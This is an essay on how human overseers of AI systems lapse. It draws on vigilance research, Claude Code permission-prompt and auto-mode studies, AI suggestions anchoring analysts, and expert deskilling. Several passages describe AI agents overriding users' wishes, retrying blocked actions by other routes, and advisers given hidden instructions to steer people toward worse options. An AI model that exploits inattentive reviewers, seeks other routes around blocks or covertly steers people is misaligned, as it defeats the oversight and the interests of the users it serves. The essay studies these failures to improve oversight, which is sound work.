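Mackworth's double jumps were over in a moment. An airport screener or radiologist examines an image that stays on the screen until they decide, which is closer to a demonstrator reading a question. Even with this extra time, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search simulated X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the proportion of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

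Researchers have since found the effect many times, including among trained radiologists and security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where at most one image in ten contained one. The effect is even larger for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a game whose players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

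Haste is part of the reason people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are slips that people can correct if given the chance. Chen and Howe accept this for easy searches, but note that in difficult ones people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

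People miss fewer rare targets when the reward for finding them is higher, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* a target's frequency influenced people more than its reward did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts such misses with the opposite effect, seen in experiments where people began to count borderline cases as targets once clear examples became scarce. Which effect occurs may depend on whether people learn if their answers were right. A clerk who never hears how the invoices turned out might therefore start holding harmless ones.

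### When a machine usually gets it right

A person who supervises a machine also has to decide how far to trust it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the program caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

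After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program caught far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the program's reliability made no difference. People seem to stop checking a predictable machine when they have something else to do.

People supervising AI can also miss problems because they check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that was writing code. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, and more alertness would have helped little because they were running generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

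Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some did not notice at the time that they had become less careful. They could also keep exchanging messages with the AI without thinking about the content, so an employer can't tell from a busy log whether a supervisor is paying attention. These self-reports explain how checking lapses but don't give a miss rate.

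### Why people miss more

One theory is that attention draws on a limited supply that runs down and needs rest to refill. The evidence for this is that performance falls faster on harder tasks, and people feel tired and stressed afterwards. A rival theory is that the supply stays the same, but people get bored and give more of their attention to other thoughts.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested the two theories on 595 students. Characters flashed on a screen for nine minutes, and the students pressed a key only when they saw a zero. During a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks, half of the students saw their accuracy score and the other half saw only a countdown. Their ability to tell zeros from other characters, on a scale explained below, fell by 0.17 per block without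 the score and by 0.03 with it. Seeing a score can't refill an exhausted supply, so this result favours the boredom theory. But nine minutes is too short to reveal much about tiredness at the end of a night shift.

People may also miss rare events because they sensibly demand more evidence for them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates a person's threshold for saying "yes" from their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the two kinds of case apart. If H is the share of targets a person reports and F is the share of harmless cases they report by mistake, sensitivity is

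$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

Suppose half of the invoices in a training course are forgeries. A clerk catches 95% of them and wrongly holds 5% of the genuine invoices, for a d′ of about 3.3. Back at work, only 1% of invoices are forgeries. The odds against a forgery have risen from even to 99 to 1, so a clerk who wants to make the fewest mistakes should demand evidence 99 times as strong. With the same d′, that clerk catches 60% of forgeries and wrongly holds about 0.12% of genuine invoices.

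This clerk is neither bored nor tired, but misses 40% of forgeries instead of 5%, the same change as in the invented example. Among 10,000 invoices, the higher threshold cuts total mistakes from 500 to about 52 but raises the number of missed forgeries from 5 to 40. The new threshold makes sense only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If paying a forged invoice does 99 times as much harm as holding a genuine one, the clerk should have kept the old threshold.

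Experiments have not settled how much of the vigilance decrement comes from a change of threshold. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies found a real loss of sensitivity, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate describe an objection by Thomson and colleagues that most people in modern vigilance tests make too few false alarms for the number to fall visibly when their threshold rises. In the invoice example, 500 genuine invoices would produce less than one false alarm on average at the higher threshold. An experimenter who sees detections fall without a matching fall in false alarms will wrongly conclude that sensitivity has dropped.

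Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included the names of animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the targets and these decoys, the threshold for responding still rose, but sensitivity no longer fell.

Klein and Feltmate think that rejecting the loss of sensitivity altogether goes too far. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 experiment that found changes in threshold, lapses and guessing, but none in sensitivity. They conclude that no single theory explains the decline.

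Low expectation must be part of why people miss rare targets. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets at once and missed the rarer one more often, whereas tiredness or boredom should have affected both equally. An employer can't change this expectation by giving people rest, because they are right that nearly everything is fine.

### What carries over to a person on call

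The imitator asks the demonstrator on call a question, with an alarm if necessary, so the demonstrator doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. Mackworth's clock is therefore only a partial match. This is an advantage over systems such as HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot constantly and decides when to step in.

However, watch-keeping also requires quick reactions, and those decline too. Klein and Feltmate describe a test that measures detection and reaction speed separately. As the session goes on, people detect fewer subtle changes and respond more slowly to an obvious signal, with more long delays. An imitator that asks for help doesn't need the demonstrator to notice subtle changes, but it still relies on a quick response.

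Lack of sleep makes this worse. In the psychomotor vigilance task, the laboratory test most like waiting for a call, a person presses a key as fast as possible when a timer starts on a screen. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects of sleep loss, even when people have had some sleep and the test lasts only three minutes. A response that takes half a second or more counts as a lapse. A delay that short can matter in traffic, though it hardly matters for an invoice. A system that runs day and night needs people on night shifts, so some of its demonstrators will be short of sleep.

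The expectation that nothing is wrong also carries over. It depends on the share of questions that need an unusual answer, which can be high even if questions are rare. If half of the clerk's questions concerned forgeries, the clerk would have reason to be suspicious of each one, even at one question a week.

Cohen's imitator may ask less useful questions. With a tiny α, it asks about many cases in which the leading model is almost certainly right, as it did in the travel agency simulation. If 99 answers in 100 are the obvious one, the demonstrator is in the same position as Wolfe's volunteers when targets appeared in 1% of trials. A smaller α strengthens Theorem 2, but the human may also learn to expect nothing unusual. The theorems don't account for this effect because they take the demonstrator's behaviour as given.

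Systems of similar ability can differ a lot in their choice of questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

In Cohen's design, the demonstrator chooses an action instead of approving one, which may prompt more thought. But a clerk who has paid the last 99 invoices can still pay the next one out of habit.

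The effect of lack of practice is harder to judge from these experiments. Mackworth's watchers were looking at the pointer the whole time, while someone who answers a sudden call must first find out what is going on. A better comparison is the drivers who had four seconds to take in the road and missed hazards that full-time drivers noticed.

Some evidence suggests that early practice helps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. In another experiment, people practised over several hundred trials until detection was nearly automatic, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. A demonstrator gets similar practice in the first busy weeks with an imitator. We can't tell from experiments with one or two sessions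 whether the benefit would last through months without requests.

### Breaks and other work

Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, but having two people take turns every half-hour doubles the wage bill. For the demonstrator on $60 an hour who gets one question in ten hours, the price per answer would rise from $600 to $1,200.

Shorter breaks may help almost as much. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, some people had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. As the watch went on, their misses increased far less than those of people without interruptions, and they slowed down much less. Such breaks take about 9% of the working time. They mainly help someone who has to watch continuously, such as a safety driver in a test car. A clerk who can read a book between questions gains more from a shorter night shift.

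A person who must spot the machine's mistakes should have nothing else to do, since Parasuraman's participants became complacent only when they had other tasks. A demonstrator on call can do other work while waiting, provided it is easy to drop. Participants who played a card game between ThriftyDAgger's calls did well both at the game and at helping the robots. Absorbing work is riskier when a delay of seconds matters, as it was for the remote drivers who had been reading.

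The most useful other work for the clerk may be a share of the job the imitator does. A clerk who handles a few dozen invoices a day without the imitator stays in practice and knows which suppliers have recently changed their bank details. The employer also gets some ordinary work for the wage.

### What planted cases cost

Airports use a more direct remedy. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so screeners see threats more often than passengers carry them. An employer could likewise mix forged invoices into a clerk's real ones. Because the employer would know which were forged, it could also give the clerk regular scores like those that helped Robison's students.

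Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only one led people to find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, people searched 1,000 simulated bags, of which 2% contained a target, without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra bags among these. In each burst, half of the bags contained a target, and people got feedback on their answers. Their miss rate on the ordinary bags was then no higher than in the bursts, but false alarms rose. The bursts added 40% to the number of bags people had to search.

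Two later studies, one with professional baggage screeners and one with people who examine cervical smears, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. But Chen and Howe note that the effect fades within a few dozen cases, so they mixed planted targets in throughout. Their volunteers searched images for a letter, and later for blurred discs that resembled tumours. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. The volunteers knew about the planted targets, as radiologists would have to.

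Chen and Howe compared this with the system in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people examine each mammogram separately and a third settles disagreements. When targets were planted, each volunteer saw half as many real images, to make room for the extra ones. Volunteers then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from images without them. In the letter search, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under the two-person system. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a trial in hospitals.

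A second reader is not an ideal remedy either, because people tend to miss the same targets. A rule that two of Waymo's agents must agree before a car passes a school bus would have the same weakness.

Planted cases are especially expensive when real questions are very rare. Suppose an imitator makes 1,000 decisions an hour and asks about one in 10,000 of them. Raising the rate to one in 100 takes 99 planted questions for every real one and multiplies the demonstrator's work by a hundred. With one-minute answers and a wage of $60 an hour, the costs are:

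| | One imitator | 100 imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions per hour | 0.1 | 10 |
| All questions per hour, with planted ones | 10 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrators needed, before and after | 1 and 1 | 1 and 17 |
| Price per real answer, before and after | $600 and $600 | $6 and $102 |

The planted questions add nothing to the wage bill for a demonstrator who serves one imitator, because she would otherwise be idle almost all the time. They increase her work from one minute in every ten hours to ten minutes in every hour. For a pool of 100 imitators, the same policy makes each real answer 17 times as expensive, though still much cheaper than with one demonstrator per imitator.

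The pool needs far fewer planted questions, because its demonstrator already answers ten questions an hour and the remaining problem is that almost all of them are harmless. If one real question in 100 involves a forgery, adding 77 planted forgeries per 100 real questions would raise the share of forgeries to 44%. The demonstrator's work would increase by 77%, rather than a hundredfold.

An employer could also send the clerk routine decisions that the imitator would have made correctly. These extra queries keep the clerk in practice and don't weaken Cohen's guarantee, but they make forgeries rarer among the questions, so the clerk has even less reason to expect one. If one question in 100 involves a forgery and the employer adds 99 harmless questions for each original question, the clerk will see a forgery once in 10,000 questions.

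Planted forgeries also affect the imitator, because it learns from the clerk's answers. A clerk who knows that many of the questions are tests will hold more invoices, including genuine ones, and the imitator will learn to hold them too.

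## Permission prompts in Claude Code: approval without review

People can also grow careless when they are asked questions too often. This happened to programmers using coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on the programmer's own computer. A wrong command can delete a month of work or publish a password, so Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. The programmer saw the proposed command and approved or rejected it.

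### Nearly everyone says yes

In March 2026, users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. The rise since March could mean that the agent had improved, or that different people were answering. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or Node, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

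*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than from growing trust. Some people may have moved their attention elsewhere. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

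Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users rejected 39% of these plans. This rate shows that people read the plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a rejection often means only that the user wanted something else.

One likely reason for the gap is that a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that the usual prompt, a bare one-line command, gives the user the least information. A user asked to approve "python3 setup.py", for example, sees the script's name but not its contents. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the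 agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports fall under both).

Even a clear prompt is sometimes not enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A $4,000 payment to a supplier can look fine to a clerk who doesn't know that the agent paid the same bill on Tuesday. Cohen's theory assumes that the demonstrator responds to the whole history, which someone who sees only the latest command can't do.

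### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people were reviewing permission prompts or approving them without review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

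The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
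|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the human rejected or the classifier flagged would have stopped 943, raising detection from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

That is less than one would expect from two independent checks. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as everything else, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

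The 0.6-point gain is also expensive. The human made a difference in one session out of about 175. If a session has 50 prompts and each takes five seconds, catching one more dangerous command takes 12 hours of clicking, or about $730 at $60 an hour. Every session in this experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one real session in 100 does, the cost rises to $73,000. That might still be worth paying to stop a command that would wipe a company's customer database, but there are probably cheaper ways to get the same protection.

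Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the declines in the vigilance experiments, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The low early rate matters more. Fatigue can explain a drop from 17% to 5%, but not why testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared.

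The testers had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing of theirs was on the computer. A programmer whose own project was at stake would presumably look harder, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the experiment supports a change to its product that lets customers use it more. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they were bad at distinguishing harmful commands from harmless ones or just unwilling to reject commands.

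Data from real use shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier approved actions. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so the comparison is skewed if the safety system flags more harmless sessions of one kind than of the other. Users also chose their mode, and may have used different modes for different work.

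Human approval worked much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, some relied on a model, and some wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Compared with the rule-writers, people who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the unwanted actions, and the model blocked 14.5 points more. Humans did slightly better than the model, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

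Yan's participants had 18 prompts in plain language, and 39% of the actions were bad. Anthropic's testers had dozens of prompts, many presumably written as shell commands, and one was for a bad action. People therefore seem able to review an agent's actions, at least for the length of an experiment, if they can understand the prompts and have reason to expect bad actions. Nobody has tried to run Claude Code under those conditions, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since most of what a coding agent does is harmless.

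### Anthropic changes the default

Anthropic had released the classifier in March as an option called auto mode. The company presented it as a safer choice for people who had switched the prompts off, and warned that anyone who carefully checked every command would arguably be worse off with it. At the time, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could have been from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

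In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it sometimes treated a request like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan.

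The human still has a role. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. The agent also still asks the user for information it needs, in every mode that allows questions. These questions are the closest thing in Claude Code to a query in Cohen's sense.

Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it shipped about 25% more pull requests. This wasn't a trial, and people who like to hand long tasks to an agent probably ship more code anyway. If the prompts caused the whole difference, they had been reducing these programmers' output by a fifth, which is a large loss for a check that stops one dangerous command in seven. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions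 as under the old default.

Some engineers still switch back to manual approval for certain work. Vorwerck interviewed one at the payroll company Gusto who checks every step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-car company Nuro, reviews any comments on a colleague's code before they go out. Before auto mode existed, Zhou started building a tool that sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person. Someone who picks out a few sessions for close reading is in a better position than Anthropic's testers, who could not know which of their prompts mattered.

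### Acting and approving

The testers' result matters for Cohen's guarantee because a person can be very likely to approve an action that they would be very unlikely to take themselves. Hardly any programmer working alone would type a command that wrecks the project, but 86% of the testers approved that kind of command when it was proposed to them.

The guarantee holds only if the person chooses the action, because Cohen's imitator makes no proposal when it asks for help. Suppose a clerk would pay a certain forged invoice once in 1,000 times. When the imitator asks the clerk to handle the invoice, the clerk pays it at that rate. But a clerk who approves proposals without reading them will pay it whenever the imitator proposes payment.

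The imitator also learns less from a rejection than from a demonstration. A clerk who holds an invoice shows what should happen to it, but one who rejects "pay" might want to hold the invoice, phone the supplier or pay half, so the imitator has to guess again. Coding agents often guess again after a rejection, and some of the participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw this as overreach because the agent had taken their objection to its goal as an objection to its method.

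Showing people the AI's proposal doesn't always make them answer faster, though employers will be tempted to show it for that reason. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, with or without labels suggested by a language model. People without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt on average. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text took 78 seconds, and those who saw the suggested labels already highlighted took 66. Part of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions had helped, so these results don't show that suggestions slow people down, but there was no sign that they saved time.

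People took the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels shifted. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to grade the language model, it scored significantly better than it did against labels people had chosen unaided. An employer who measured an imitator by how often the clerk agrees with its proposals would likewise score it higher than if the clerk had answered unaided.

### How much of the answer is an echo

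The clearest measurement so far comes from a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to work out whether a farm advice programme had been effective. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent then made the best honest case for that method.

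Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. The match with the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved the dangerous command is a coincidence. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

These were close calls in an unfamiliar field, and the agent had instructions to take sides, so 86% is probably near the top of the range. A clerk who has handled a supplier for ten years should be harder to sway, and a bare suggestion should sway people less than an argument. But an imitator queries the demonstrator when its models disagree, which will often be in close cases. A clear right answer doesn't fully protect people either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*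 (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options, one of them best by design, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points.

Experience may not help much either. The Transmitter recounts an older study in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, although most of the agents, unlike the students, didn't admit it.

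A simple model turns the analysts' 86% into a cost for the imitator. Suppose that a person goes along with the suggestion with probability r, whatever it is, and otherwise chooses as they would have done unprompted. If p is the probability that they would have chosen the suggested action by themselves, then

$$P(\text{approve}) = r + (1 - r)\,p.$$

With p at 0.5 and approval at 0.86, r is 0.72.

In the clerk example from the start, the clerk pays such invoices 90% of the time under model A and 50% of the time under model B. The imitator suggests paying, and the clerk agrees.

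| | Clerk pays unprompted | Clerk approves "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| If B is true | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Evidence for A over B | 1.8 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |

Nearly five approvals are needed to provide as much evidence as one unprompted payment. A rejection keeps its full value as evidence, favouring B by 5 to 1 in both columns, because in this model nobody rejects a suggestion out of habit. Counting both kinds of answer, the imitator learns between a fifth and a quarter as much from a question with a suggestion attached as from an open one. Attaching a suggestion is therefore a worthwhile way to learn about the clerk only if it cuts the clerk's time by the same factor.

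That assumes the imitator accounts for the habit. If it treats every approval as a free choice, it will become far too confident. In the earlier example, with α at 0.1, four payments in a row were enough to remove B from the top set. If B is the true model, four unprompted payments in a row happen about 6% of the time, but four approvals in a row happen 55% of the time. Theorem 2 limits the chance of losing the true model to 25% in this case, but that limit applies to a clerk who chooses freely, and this clerk mostly approves what is proposed.

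If the imitator's models included the habit of approving without review, the imitator would no longer be overconfident. But it would then converge to imitating a clerk who approves whatever it proposes, just as it converged to imitating the inattentive clerk.

### Questions that draw real answers

The obvious remedy is to leave out the suggestion, giving the clerk the invoice, the order and the supplier's history but no recommendation. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. When Anthropic added back the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far.

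Open questions take longer to answer, though, and the answers can still be wrong, as when the agent answered "No" about the school bus in Austin.

If the employer wants the clerk to see the imitator's suggestion, perhaps because it sometimes catches the clerk's mistakes, the clerk should answer before seeing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose this as one of several formats, though they didn't test it. The system needs to record the clerk's first answer, and the imitator should learn from that answer, because the clerk may change it after seeing the suggestion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. If the second answer takes effect, though, the action is no longer quite the demonstrator's, and the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

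Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents should give the best case for every option. In their trial, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other method, and in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cohen's imitator asks for help when its top models disagree, so it could pose a fairer question by listing each model's top action in random order, without showing which ranks first. The list also needs a space for entering a different action, because otherwise the clerk who would have phoned the supplier will pick "hold".

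When a person has to give approval, the plan figures suggest asking about larger pieces of work, such as whole plans. Someone who rejects 39% of plans is clearly making decisions, and one plan can replace fifty prompts. The prompt can also describe an action's effect, such as "deletes 212 files that have no backup", instead of showing the command. Yan's participants saw roughly this kind of description. But a plan doesn't specify everything the agent will do, so something still has to check that the agent's actions stay within it.

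Whatever the format, an employer can measure how often the clerk simply repeats the imitator's suggestion by having the system leave the suggestion out of a random share of questions. Asking the clerk would not work, since so few of the analysts mentioned the agent. If the clerk pays 95% of invoices when the imitator suggests it and 80% of comparable ones when it suggests nothing, r is 0.75. About 75 questions of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size, which is three weeks' work for a clerk who gets ten questions a day. The answers given without a suggestion are also the most useful to the imitator.

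## Endoscopists who work with AI: how a human expert changes over time

A demonstrator can fall into the habit of approving prompts within an afternoon, but they may stay on call for years. Over that time they may lose skill, learn new things, start passing on a chatbot's answers, or leave and hand over to someone else. An imitator that asks few questions will get little evidence of these changes.

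The best-known evidence that experts get worse when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

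### Before and after AI in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the centres switched the tool on or off according to the date of the appointment, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

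The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than 22.4% but no better than the original 28.4%. The number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, stayed the same.

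The study wasn't randomised, and the mix of patients changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

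The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, one of the experts in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland suspending its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. If these patients replaced screening patients, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies did.

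Osmani also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, similarly suggest that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. An imitator would copy the lower detection rate whatever the cause, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

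### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor in the trial worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

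| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 falls outside that range, although the two studies measured different things.

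Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The tool also didn't help the experienced Norwegians while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. A commentary titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed that result. But over three years, doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

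The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to the letters. The six-point drop is therefore not an established effect of working with AI.

The studies may understate the risk for a demonstrator on call, because all these doctors kept examining patients. A clerk whose imitator handles 99% of invoices loses far more practice. Airline pilots are a closer match, and the reply cites research in which heavy use of automation eroded their manual flying skills.

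### Demonstrators who ask a chatbot

A demonstrator's answers can also change because the demonstrator starts getting them from another source, such as a language model. Researchers have mostly studied this among people who do small paid tasks online. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up on the platform Prolific, estimated that about a third of the summaries were machine-written. Summaries are easy to hand to a chatbot, so these rates may be higher than for other tasks.

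Data from 2025 shows a wide gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on both and looked for people who copied the questions and pasted in answers. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystrokes from 928 people on Prolific and found that about 9% submitted text they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter them.

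Occasional use is more common. Stanford GSB reports a survey in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model in some of their survey work. Their answers couldn't affect their eligibility for future studies, so they had little reason to lie. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, nobody on Prolific admitted using one, including the people whose pasting showed that they had.

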